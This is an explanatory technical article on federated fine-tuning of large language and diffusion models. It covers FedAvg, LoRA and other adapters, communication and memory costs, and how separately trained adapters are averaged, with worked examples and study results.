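# Federated fine-tuning of large language and diffusion models: requirements, evidence and unproven privacy guarantees

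## What is federated fine-tuning?

Federated fine-tuning lets several institutions adapt one generative AI model to all of their data while each keeps its data on its own computers. It starts from a base model, a language or image model that a developer has already trained on a very large general dataset. Fine-tuning means training that model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Each institution does this locally and sends a central server only the changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The server combines the changes into one shared model. Federated learning is the wider term for any training that exchanges model updates instead of data.

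In the standard example, a few hospitals want a language model that reads clinical notes and marks every medical problem, drug, test and treatment, and how these relate to one another. Each hospital has plenty of notes but few that a specialist has annotated, and privacy rules and internal governance keep it from sharing patient records with the others. The simplest way to train the model would be to pool all the notes on one server and fine-tune it there. Without pooling, each hospital can fine-tune alone, but only on a small set that reflects its own patients and its doctors' writing habits. Federated fine-tuning lets the hospitals train a model on all their records while each keeps its own records separate.

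Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested all of these on this task in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a freely downloadable language model with about eight billion parameters. Their main measure was strict F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when the model misses an item or marks one wrongly. Only exact matches count. With two sites, the federated model scored 0.850 at finding medical terms in MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care notes, against 0.856 for a model trained on the pooled notes. At linking the terms to each other, the federated model scored 0.860, against 0.648 for single-site training. However, the hospitals were simulated, each using an existing research dataset. The single-site score is also an average that includes a model trained only on the other site's notes, which makes training alone look worse than it would to a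 hospital testing on its own patients.

Real federations exist too. Fred Hutch, a cancer center in Seattle, describes the same problem in *Sharing AI insights without sharing patient data* (2025). It can train a model only on its own data, though the model would work better with data from Boston, New York and Baltimore. According to Dana-Farber, the Cancer AI Alliance, which joins Fred Hutch with Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins, has since launched a federated platform for cancer research in general, not specifically for language models.

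### One round of FedAvg

Federated training runs in rounds. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, who coined the term federated learning, also gave the procedure that most later work starts from: federated averaging, or FedAvg. For the hospitals, one round goes like this:

1. The server sends each participating hospital the current shared model.
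2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records for a set number of passes, adjusting the parameters a little after every small batch.
3. Each hospital sends its adjusted parameters back.
4. The server takes a weighted average of them, which becomes the shared model for the next round.

The average is

$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the full list of parameters from hospital $k$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples it holds, and $N$ is the total across the hospitals taking part. If three hospitals hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 notes, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If one particular parameter comes back as 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80, its new shared value is 0.12 + 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.35. The server does the same for every other parameter.

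Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. If $F_k(w)$ is the average loss on hospital $k$'s data, the average loss over all the hospitals' data is $\sum_k (n_k/N) F_k(w)$, which weights each hospital by its data size. FedAvg uses the same weights, so if each hospital took one training step using all its data, the averaged model would be exactly the one that a single step on the pooled data would produce. But sending models back and forth is slow, so FedAvg gives up this exactness and has each hospital take many steps before it reports back. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way.

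Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks can work well when the networks start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. In FedAvg, all clients start each round from the same parameters, and in fine-tuning even the first round starts from a well-trained base model.

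Unlike those two sets of 600 images, hospital records are not random draws from one collection. In the data that Li and colleagues used, MIMIC-III has nearly twice as many drug mentions as the notes from a Texas physicians' group, because the patients differ. Researchers call data non-IID when its distribution varies between clients, the participants that each keep their own data. The more the clients' data differ, the less likely a training step that improves the model for one client is to improve it for the others.

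### Institutions and devices

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings for federated learning. In one, the clients are institutions such as hospitals or banks, known as silos. There are typically between 2 and 100 of them, and they are almost always online. The server can address each client by name, and each can take part in every round and keep information from one round to the next.

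In the other situation, the clients are up to ten billion phones and similar devices. Only a fraction are available at any moment, because a phone usually joins only while charging and on wi-fi. System designers expect at least 5% of the devices in a round to drop out before it ends, and each phone will probably take part only once during the whole training. *A Survey on Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) puts the devices' usual memory at 4 to 12 GB, which is not enough to fine-tune a mainstream language model in full. For now, large models suit silos far better than phones, even though many experiments simulate a hundred small clients.

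Silos may also be competitors, like the drug companies that use Apheris's software to fine-tune a model of molecular structures. These companies probably wouldn't share their structures with each other directly. Apheris reports in *FEDERATED NETWORK* that five of them jointly fine-tuned the model on more than 20,000 private structures without pooling any, and that the result beat every model fine-tuned on one partner's data alone. Apheris sells the software, and outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because the training and test structures are private.

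### Two kinds of model, two losses

The FedAvg formula does not depend on what the model generates. For averaging, a language model and an image model differ only in the loss $F_k$ that each client minimises.

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fine-tuning uses pairs of a prompt $x$ and a desired answer $y$. For the hospitals, $x$ would be a clinical note with an instruction and $y$ the correctly marked-up version. The loss is next-token cross-entropy:

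$$L = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. A correct token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if the probability is 0.01. Training therefore adjusts the model most strongly for answer tokens to which it gave a low probability.

A diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, learns to remove noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe in its simplest form. Take a real image $x_0$, draw random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, pick a step $t$ between 1 and 1,000 at random, and mix the two:

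$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ follows a fixed schedule that falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. On the schedule that Ho and colleagues chose, the image at step 500 has a weight of about 0.28 and the noise a weight of about 0.96. By step 1,000 the image's weight is below 0.01 and practically nothing of it is left. The network takes in $x_t$ and $t$ and outputs a guess at the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$. The loss is the squared error of that guess:

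$$L = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2$$

A diffusion model generates a new image by starting from pure noise and running its network 1,000 times, removing a little of the predicted noise at each step. Hospitals with chest X-rays instead of notes could follow the same four steps of FedAvg and change only the loss.

### LoRA

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, so each round would send the entire model to every hospital and back. Most federated work avoids this by training an adapter, a small set of new parameters added to a base model that stays fixed. The most common adapter is low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced for fine-tuning in one place.

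Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. A layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_0$ to produce an output $h$. LoRA leaves $W_0$ alone and adds a second path beside it:

$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns. The number $r$, the rank, is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. $A$ compresses the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands these to the full width of the output. For example, a 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 parameters. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ have 65,536 parameters each, or 131,072 together, which is 128 times fewer.

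Training starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so $BA$ is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the base model. After training, one can add $BA$ to $W_0$ once, so the finished model runs no slower than the original.

The saving restricts fine-tuning, because $BA$ can express only changes of rank $r$ or less. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a model to a new task seldom needs more. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, they found that a rank of one or two could suffice where the full rank was 12,288. But they trained on one dataset at a time, so their result does not establish what rank a federation needs when its members' data would change the model in different ways.

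In a federation, each hospital downloads the base model once and then exchanges only $A$ and $B$ with the server. In the hospital experiment, these matrices contained 41.9 million parameters, about 0.5% of the eight-billion-parameter model. The server can apply FedAvg to the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately, but this introduces an error because the product of the two averages is not the average of the products. Many later methods try to correct this error.

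All of this assumes that the hospitals are allowed to hold the base model's weights. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models* that developers increasingly withhold the weights as commercial assets. Researchers have proposed workarounds, such as giving clients a compressed substitute for the model, or leaving the model on its owner's servers and adjusting only the input prompts. The usual practice is to choose a model with open weights.

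### From phones to language models

McMahan and colleagues at Google had in mind the photos people take and the text they type on their phones. Earlier researchers had averaged separately trained models, but in data centers, on at most 16 machines, and without considering uneven or non-IID data. FedAvg was meant for clients that hold very different amounts and kinds of data and communicate over slow connections. Google later used federated learning in its Gboard keyboard, and by 2019 researchers had described uses for data silos in finance, drug discovery and health records.

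Once large pre-trained models became available, participants in a federation could adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. In *Foundational Models and Federated Learning*, Hatfaludi and Serban (2025) reviewed more than 250 articles and found a slight shift from pre-training such models in a federation towards customising existing ones. They think the likely causes are the growing cost of pre-training and the arrival of methods like LoRA that need less compute.

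Zhang, Vahidian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building the Federated GPT*, were the first to combine LoRA and FedAvg directly for instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on pairs of an instruction and a good response. In their method, FedIT, clients train LoRA adapters and the server averages them. They split a public set of about 15,000 instructions among 100 simulated clients and fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, for 20 rounds with 5 randomly chosen clients in each. The adapter had 17.9 million parameters, 0.26% of the model.

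GPT-4 graded the answers to 20 new questions, comparing two models at a time. FedIT scored 131.7 against the base model's 114.0. It also beat three models, each trained on a single client's data, which scored between 116.1 and 121.3. It lost to a model trained on the pooled instructions, 130.7 to 142.2.

Twenty questions and one AI judge provide only weak evidence. The comparison with pooling also put FedIT at a greater disadvantage than is apparent. Each of the 20 rounds used 5 of the 100 clients, drawn at random, so about 36 clients would be expected never to take part, and the pooled model probably had much more data to learn from. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to differences between the clients' instructions.

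### Who could learn something about the data

Keeping data local is not itself a privacy guarantee. The records stay where they are, but each update is a product of those records, and so is the finished model. Avent and colleagues state plainly that basic federated learning offers "no formal guarantee of privacy". Several parties are in a position to learn something:

- Whoever runs the server receives the update of every client in every round. An honest but curious operator only studies them. A malicious one can also tamper with the training.
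- The other clients receive the shared model each round and can compare one version with the next. In a federation of just two hospitals, either one can subtract its own contribution from the average and is left with the other's, provided it knows the weights.
- An outsider who breaks into the server or into a client's machine gains access to whatever passes through that machine.
- Users of the finished model can put questions to it, and if they have its weights they can examine those as well. They may number in the millions, and nobody can recall a model that is already in their hands.

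McMahan and colleagues recognized from the start that a model update can reveal the data used to compute it. Their example was a bag-of-words model with separate parameters for each word. Training on a message changes only the parameters of words that occur in it, so the update reveals which words the person typed. They considered it harder, but not impossible, to recover data from the sum of many updates to a large neural network. Later researchers have reconstructed training examples from updates to such networks.

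McMahan and colleagues also observed that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. This is correct, but it gives a patient little assurance, because the upper limit is still everything in the raw data. A stronger guarantee requires adding something to FedAvg, such as differential privacy, which uses random noise to limit how much any one record can affect the result.

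## What must each institution be able to compute and send?

To take part in a federation, an institution has to fit the model into the memory of its own machines, train it there, and exchange an update with the server every round. The total traffic is a simple product:

$$\text{traffic} = \text{clients per round} \times \text{rounds} \times 2 \times \text{bytes per update}$$

The factor of 2 counts the download and the upload.

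Gao, Scamarcia and colleagues (2025), in *FlowerTune*, measured this for 26 language models, using public datasets that they split among simulated institutions. In one run, four clients per round fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model, for 15 rounds. They trained DoRA adapters, a variant of LoRA that learns the size and the direction of the weights separately. In total, 12.31 GB passed between the server and the clients. There were 4 × 15 × 2 = 120 transfers, so each was about 0.103 GB. Without adapters, each transfer would have to include all 7.25 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter that is 14.5 GB, or 141 times as much. On a connection of 100 Mbit/s, the difference looks like this:

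| | Adapter only | All weights at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| One transfer | 0.103 GB, 8 seconds | 14.5 GB, 19 minutes |
| One client that joins all 15 rounds | 3.1 GB, 4 minutes | 435 GB, 10 hours |
| All 120 transfers, one after another | 12.3 GB, 16 minutes | 1,740 GB, 39 hours |

Using a smaller model does not always reduce traffic, because institutions send only the adapter. Phi-4-mini has about half as many parameters as Mistral-7B, but its run transferred 21.03 GB.

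### Smaller updates

IA3 is an even smaller adapter than LoRA. It adds only vectors of multipliers, which rescale the signals inside each layer. On LLaMA2-7B, IA3 adds about 0.6 million parameters, compared with 8.4 million for LoRA at rank 16 on two matrices per layer. Because IA3 can only rescale what a layer already computes, it can express fewer changes than LoRA. In *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data*, Sherpa.ai (2026) compared the two on medical questions and financial texts, using its own federated learning platform, and reports that IA3 was more efficient and lost little accuracy.

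A federation can also keep LoRA but train only one of its two matrices. All clients fix $A$ at the same random values, then train and send only $B$. This also removes the error that comes from averaging $A$ and $B$ separately. Franklin (2026), in *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching*, recorded the traffic in a simulation with ten clients, 15 rounds and 3,000 training examples. With TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), sending both matrices took 2,578 MB in total, while freezing $A$ from the start took 983 MB. A compromise, training both matrices for six rounds and then freezing $A$, took 1,533 MB.

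Freezing $A$ saves more than half of the traffic because $B$ is the smaller matrix. One of the two weight matrices that Franklin adapted in each layer has 2,048 columns and 256 rows, so $B$ makes up just 36% of the adapter. Training both matrices throughout lowered the loss on unseen instructions by 0.599. Freezing $A$ from the start reduced that improvement by about 4%, and freezing it after six rounds reduced it by about 1%. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, freezing $A$ partway through saved 30% of the traffic instead of 40%, and accuracy on four standard tests stayed within half a percentage point of that from sending both matrices.

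Clients can also compress what they send. Quantisation uses fewer bits for each number, while sparsification sends only the largest changes and holds the rest for a later round. Franklin cites earlier work in which 8-bit numbers barely reduced accuracy, and other work in which clients sent only 0.1% of their gradients, but did not test either technique on LoRA. Clients sent the TinyLlama adapters at 32 bits per number. Using 16 bits would have halved the traffic, a larger reduction than the compromise achieved, without freezing anything.

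### Fewer rounds

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Federated Fine-Tuning* that large pre-trained models need only one round. They fine-tuned language models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters on two instruction and question-answering datasets. In some runs they split one dataset at random among 10 clients. In others they used 20 clients, half with data from one dataset and half with data from the other. They compared three rounds with one, giving each client the same total local training in both cases.

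One round scored close to several rounds, and sometimes higher. Llama-13b with LoRA, trained on one of the datasets, scored 58.1% on a set of science questions after one round and 55.7% after three. The smaller Gemma-2b, trained on both datasets, did better with more rounds on a general knowledge test, scoring 35.1% after one and 37.7% after three. Wang and colleagues also tried an image generator, Stable Diffusion, with five clients. Its scores for how well images matched their prompts were practically identical, at 0.3343 after one round and 0.3345 after five.

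Their explanation is that fine-tuning barely moves a large model. With only one round, clients never return to a common starting point. Each continues from its own parameters, and its gradients drift away from what they would have been in ordinary FedAvg. Wang and colleagues bound the resulting difference between the two final models by

$$\lVert \varepsilon \rVert \le L\,\tau\,(Tk)\,m\,\lVert w_0 \rVert$$

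where $w_0$ is the base model's parameters, $m$ the number of clients and $Tk$ the number of local training steps. $L$ measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move, and $\tau$ how far fine-tuning moves them relative to their original size. They found both to be much smaller for large pre-trained models than for small networks. The bound leaves out the learning rate, so it explains the trend but does not predict how large the gap will be.

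The comparison also favoured the single round, because the alternative was only three rounds and fine-tuning had little to add on some tests. On the general knowledge test, Llama-13b scored 46.2% before fine-tuning, 46.8% after three rounds and 47.9% after one. Wang and colleagues stopped at three because the models began to overfit soon afterwards. That was reasonable for their datasets, but it leaves open whether one round is enough for a task that the base model does badly and that takes dozens of rounds to learn. Even if one round is enough, going from three rounds to one saves only a factor of three here, while going from all weights to an adapter saved a factor of 141.

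### A seed and one number in place of an update

Zeroth-order training reduces traffic far more than any of this. Ordinary training uses backpropagation, which works backwards through the network and calculates a gradient with one number for every parameter. Zeroth-order training never calculates the gradient. It estimates the slope of the loss in one random direction at a time, by running the model forwards twice. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Full-Parameter Tuning of Billion-Sized Language Models*, used it in a method called FedKSeed. One training step goes like this:

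1. The client picks a seed, which is an integer, and feeds it to a random number generator. The generator produces a direction $z$, with one random number for each of the model's parameters.
2. The client shifts all parameters a tiny distance $\epsilon$ along $z$ and computes the loss on a training example. Then it shifts them the same distance the opposite way and computes the loss again.
3. It calculates the slope, $g = \dfrac{L(w+\epsilon z) - L(w-\epsilon z)}{2\epsilon}$. With losses of 2.013 and 2.009 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.001, $g$ is 2.
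4. It updates the model to $w - \eta\, g\, z$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

The update changes every parameter, and for a model with three billion parameters $z$ has three billion entries. But the generator always produces the same $z$ from a given seed, so anyone with the generator and the base model can reproduce the whole update from two numbers, the seed and $g$.

The difficulty is that a client has to replay everyone's updates to obtain the current model. With 50 clients per round, 200 steps each and 30 rounds, there are 300,000 of them. Qin and colleagues calculate that replaying these for a three-billion-parameter model takes over five hours on an NVIDIA V100, a data-center GPU, and over 60 hours on an Apple M2. Their solution is to let clients choose from only 4,096 seeds. The server keeps one running total $a_j$ of the slopes for each seed $j$, and a client computes the current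 model as

$$w = w_0 - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{4096} a_j z_j$$

In each round a client downloads the 4,096 totals at four bytes each, plus one four-byte seed from which it can generate all the others. It uploads 200 seed-slope pairs at eight bytes each. This adds up to 17,988 bytes, whatever the size of the model.

In the reported tests, FedKSeed scored 29.8 on a measure of overlap with reference answers after fine-tuning LLaMA-3B on several hundred tasks, compared with 28.1 for FedIT, which averages LoRA adapters. Full fine-tuning with FedAvg scored only 27.9, which is surprising because it uses exact gradients, while FedKSeed uses rough estimates. The settings used for FedAvg were probably not the best ones for it.

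*SeedFlood* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026) used the same method without a server. Its 16 clients formed a ring, and each passed every new pair on to its neighbours until all had received it. Each link carried about 400 KB over the entire training run. Exchanging all 1.3 billion parameters of the language model OPT-1.3B instead put 526 GB on each link, which takes about 12 hours to send at 100 Mbit/s. SeedFlood's scores were 4% lower than those of this full exchange on OPT-1.3B, and 1.1% lower on the newer Qwen3-1.7B.

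SeedFlood also needed many more steps, because the slope in one random direction is a poor guide to the best direction. Kim and colleagues trained it for 5,000 steps and the ordinary methods for 500. With 16 clients, SeedFlood took three to five times as many steps to reach the same loss as ordinary training with small adapters. An ordinary step requires roughly as much computation as three forward passes, since the backward pass requires about twice as much as the forward pass. A zeroth-order step requires two forward passes, so 5,000 of them require nearly seven times as much computation as 500 ordinary steps on batches of the same size. The disadvantage shrinks in larger federations, where the errors in many clients' estimates partly cancel out.

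An institution with a decent connection loses more time than it saves this way. At the speeds Qin and colleagues report, replaying 4,096 seeds takes about four minutes on the V100 and around 50 minutes on the M2, and a client has to do it every round. Sending an adapter like FlowerTune's takes eight seconds each way.

### Fitting the model into memory

Each site still has to run the base model, whichever method it uses to send less. Training with backpropagation also requires storing the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate results that backpropagation reuses. Each trained parameter also needs a gradient and usually two running averages, which the common optimiser Adam uses to set the size of each step. Full fine-tuning therefore takes four numbers per parameter, or about 54 GB for the 6.7 billion parameters of LLaMA2-7B at 16 bits per number, without the activations. Qin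 and colleagues measured 39.1 GB for full fine-tuning of the smaller LLaMA-3B. FedKSeed needed only 7.8 GB because it uses no gradients and stores no activations.

With LoRA, only the adapter needs gradients and running averages, so the frozen base model takes up most of the memory. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-Efficient Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models via Layer Pruning*, measured 26.9 GB for LLaMA2-7B with LoRA. The base model's weights took up 92.8% of that memory, the activations 7.2% and the LoRA matrices 0.018%. The weights used nearly four bytes per parameter, so they seem to have been stored at 32 bits. At 16 bits they would need half as much memory.

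QLoRA stores the frozen weights at 4 bits and trains ordinary LoRA matrices beside them. The weights of an eight-billion-parameter model then take up about 4 GB instead of 16 GB. Rounding makes the base model slightly less accurate, and training slows down because the computer has to convert the weights back whenever it uses them. Sherpa.ai found that QLoRA, like IA3, reduced accuracy only slightly. QLoRA does not reduce network traffic, because its adapter is as large as LoRA's.

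A model's weights do not always take up most of the memory. Gao and colleagues' Mistral-7B run needed 25.3 GB per client when the training data were general instructions, with answers averaging 677 characters. It needed only 17.3 GB on financial texts, where the answers averaged 9 characters. Llama-3.2-1B needed 27.5 GB on the general instructions, more than Mistral-7B, although it has about a sixth as many parameters. The likely reason is its larger vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens compared with Mistral's 33,000, because a model in training computes a score for every token in its vocabulary at every position in the text. An institution should therefore measure memory use on its own texts before it buys hardware.

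For devices that cannot hold the whole model, Wu, Li and colleagues propose FedPruner, which leaves out some of the layers. Each client first runs the model on its own data and compares the layers' outputs. It then groups similar layers, making as many groups as the number of layers it can hold. It draws one layer at random from each group, with better odds for layers that change their input more, and trains LoRA matrices only on those layers. The choice of layers matters, because removing ten of LLaMA2-7B's 32 layers by any of six simpler rules made the model much worse, although removing a single middle layer did hardly any harm.

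FedPruner reduced peak memory by 75%. In the simulation, only 15% of the devices had enough memory to train LLaMA2-7B with ordinary LoRA, and none could train LLaMA2-13B. FedPruner let the others take part, and its 7B model scored about 5% higher than the one trained with FedIT, which could use only those 15% of devices. FedPruner's first step still requires running every layer, though a device with little memory could load them one at a time.

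### When the owner withholds the model

Off-site tuning is meant for clients that have enough memory to hold the model but don't have permission to. The model's owner gives the clients a reduced version, they train part of it, and the owner inserts the trained part into the full model.

*FedBiOT* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this with LLaMA2-7B. The owner sets aside the last two or four layers for the clients to train. It drops some earlier layers at regular intervals and trains the shortened stack on public data to imitate the complete one. The clients receive both parts but train LoRA matrices only on the last layers. After each round, the server averages these matrices and adjusts the shortened stack to fit them.

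Three clients trained the model this way on school maths problems for 500 rounds. When a fifth of the earlier layers were removed during training, the full model with the new last layers solved 15.2% of the test problems. When half were removed, it solved 14.0%. The original model had solved 13.4% with worked examples in the prompt. But the shortened models that the clients held solved only 3.4% and 1.8%, respectively, so the clients have to send their questions to the owner to benefit from their own training. Wu and colleagues suggest using the shortened model for questions that are too sensitive to send, but a hospital would then have to use the much weaker model for the notes it wanted to protect.

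*FedProxy* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gets better results by giving clients more of the model. The owner removes the half of the layers that change their input least, and the clients train LoRA matrices on the rest. The owner then copies the trained layers back into the full model. On LLaMA2-7B, this reached about 90% of the accuracy of fine-tuning on pooled data for both question answering and language understanding, while FedOT, an earlier version of off-site tuning, reached 72% and 66%. Each client first downloads 3.5 billion parameters, which at 16 bits is 7 GB and takes just over nine minutes at 100 Mbit/s. It then exchanges about 76 million parameters per round. This is four times as many as with FedOT but takes only 12 seconds at that speed.

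But the owner's protection is weak. Fan and colleagues say they reduce exposure but offer no formal guarantee. They point out that the half-size model is poor before training, when it scored 0.37 on average, against 0.50 for the full original. After federated training, however, it scored 0.64. Each client then holds a model that beats the owner's original on these tasks and is built from half of the original's layers. A company that regards its weights as a trade secret would probably not agree to this.

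### Who is still limited by bandwidth or memory?

Bandwidth is hardly a constraint any more for institutions that use LoRA. Franklin calls communication the main burden of federated LoRA, but the study's own figures suggest that training takes far longer. Its 34 main runs took about 285 hours on an Apple desktop chip, or about eight hours each. The chip trained the ten clients one after another, so each client needed about 50 minutes of computing per run. In the same run, each client sends and receives about 270 MB, which takes 22 seconds at 100 Mbit/s. A faster GPU would narrow the gap, but at these sizes training would have to be more than a hundred times faster before the transfers took longer.

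Bandwidth still matters for full fine-tuning, for sites with a slow or metered connection, and for phones. The survey by Wu and colleagues cites a 2023 Cisco report that about 30% of phones and similar devices still use 2G or 3G networks with less than 10 Mbit/s. At 10 Mbit/s, FlowerTune's adapter takes 82 seconds to transfer each way, and the server has to wait for the slowest device in the round. But most phones would run out of memory before they had anything to send. Even at 4 bits, the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model take up about 3.5 GB, which would nearly fill a smaller phone's memory before it stored any activations.

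Memory determines which model hospitals and banks can choose. In Gao and colleagues' tests, instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters needed between 17 and 60 GB, so one data-center GPU with 80 GB is enough for any of them. With 70 billion parameters, the weights alone take up 140 GB at 16 bits, so every site needs at least two such GPUs. QLoRA would reduce the weights to 35 GB, and the model would then fit on one GPU if the texts are short enough. All members have to train the same base model, so the member with the least memory limits the choice for everyone unless it prunes layers or rents a larger machine.

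## How are separately trained adapters combined?

Averaging the LoRA matrices $B$ and $A$ separately, as FedIT does, introduces an error because only their product $BA$ changes the model.

Suppose each matrix is a single number, and two hospitals of equal size return $(B, A) = (1, 2)$ and $(3, 1)$. Their updates are the products $BA$, 2 and 3, which average 2.5. Averaging $B$ and $A$ separately gives 2 and 1.5, which produce an update of 3.

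With $\bar B$ and $\bar A$ as the averages over $N$ clients, the size of the error follows from one identity:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (B_i-\bar B)(A_i-\bar A) \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i B_iA_i \;-\; \bar B\bar A$$

Multiplying out the left side gives the average of the products, minus $2\bar B\bar A$, plus $\bar B\bar A$. In the example, the first hospital is 1 below the average $B$ and 0.5 above the average $A$, and the second is the reverse. The deviations multiply to −0.5 for each hospital, so the true average is 0.5 below 3. The identity also holds for matrices and for averages weighted by data size.

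The error is zero if all clients have the same $A$ or the same $B$. Otherwise it grows as the clients diverge, and faster than the updates themselves. All clients start a round from the same $B$ and $A$. If client $i$ changes them by $b_i$ and $a_i$, its new product is

$$(B+b_i)(A+a_i) = BA + b_iA + Ba_i + b_ia_i$$

Averaging the factors separately gives the correct average for the first three terms but not for $b_ia_i$. If every client's changes to both factors double, the middle terms double but the error quadruples. In *Exact Aggregation for Federated and Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma (2024) measured the error in small language models and found that it was larger after ten local passes over the data than after three, and that it shrank from one round to the next.

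### Different factors, same update

The pairs $(B, A)$ and $(-B, -A)$ have the same product, so they represent the same update. If one hospital returned the first pair and another returned the second, averaging the two factors separately would give zero for both, and the update would be lost. More generally, $BR$ and $R^\top A$ have the same product as $B$ and $A$ for any rotation $R$ of the adapter's $r$ internal dimensions.

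The shared starting point makes complete cancellation unlikely. To get from $A$ to $-A$ within one round, a hospital would have to change every entry by twice its magnitude, and fine-tuning normally makes much smaller changes.

*FedRot-LoRA* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without this alignment. Three simulated clients fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a 355-million-parameter language model, on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy. When each client applied a random rotation to its factors before sending them, accuracy fell to 31.8%, no better than guessing, although the rotations left every client's own update unchanged. Since plain averaging worked well without the rotations, ordinary clients' factors must stay fairly well aligned during training.

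### Keeping one factor the same everywhere

Freezing $A$ at the same random values $A_0$ for all clients reduces traffic and makes averaging the $B_i$ exact, because the average of $B_iA_0$ is $\bar BA_0$. *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (Sun, Li et al., 2024) calls this method FFA-LoRA.

Freezing $A$ makes an adapter less flexible, because it can respond only to $r$ randomly chosen combinations of the layer's inputs. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) proves that training $B$ cannot reach the best update if that update depends on anything else. In *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a small network trained on handwritten digits with FFA-LoRA got stuck at about 55% accuracy. Large language models usually lose much less accuracy, probably because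 they have many adapted layers and many solutions that work about equally well.

Chen and colleagues propose RoLoRA, which alternates between training the adapter's two factors. In odd rounds, the clients keep the shared $A$ fixed and train $B$, and the server averages the $B$ matrices. In even rounds, they keep the new $B$ fixed and train $A$. Each average is exact, and both factors are eventually trained. RoLoRA sends as little per round as a method that trains one factor, but it needs at least two rounds to train the whole adapter. With only one round, it is the same as FFA-LoRA. Chen and colleagues found that, with 50 clients, RoLoRA converged faster than both FFA-LoRA and plain averaging, whereas Sun and colleagues dismiss alternation as slow to converge.

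### Keeping the whole average

When clients train both factors at once, the exact average usually doesn't fit into an adapter of the original size. Each $B_iA_i$ has rank at most $r$, but the clients may have changed the layer in different directions, so the average of $N$ such matrices can have rank up to $Nr$. With 50 clients and rank-4 adapters, for example, it can have rank 200. If the clients then trained adapters of that larger size, the rank of the next average could be $N$ times larger again.

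FedEx-LoRA, the method that Singhal and colleagues propose, avoids this by putting the excess into the frozen weights:

1. The server averages $B$ and $A$ separately, as in FedIT, and the clients continue training from these averages.
2. The server also calculates the residual, which is the average of the products minus the product of the averages.
3. Each client adds the residual to its copy of the base model's weights and never trains it.

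In the example with single numbers, the adapter becomes $(2, 1.5)$ and the base weight falls by 0.5, so the total change is 2.5.

The server has to send the residual, which can take as much space as $N$ adapters. It can send a compressed version instead, but then the average is no longer exact. The adapter alone also no longer holds the full result, so anyone who uses it needs the accumulated residuals too. A client that stores its base model at 4 bits would lose part of each residual to rounding, unless it kept the residuals separately.

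Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *FLoRA*, keep the average exact by stacking the factors. The server places the $B$ matrices side by side and the $A$ matrices on top of each other, and multiplies each $A_i$ by its client's data share $p_i$:

$$\begin{bmatrix} B_1 & B_2 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} p_1A_1 \\ p_2A_2 \end{bmatrix} = p_1B_1A_1 + p_2B_2A_2$$

For the two hospitals this is 1 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. The clients add the product to their model and start the next round with a new adapter, in which $A$ is random and $B$ is zero. Chen and colleagues say that FLoRA compresses the average afterwards, but in Wang and colleagues' description of FLoRA, the server only stacks the adapters.

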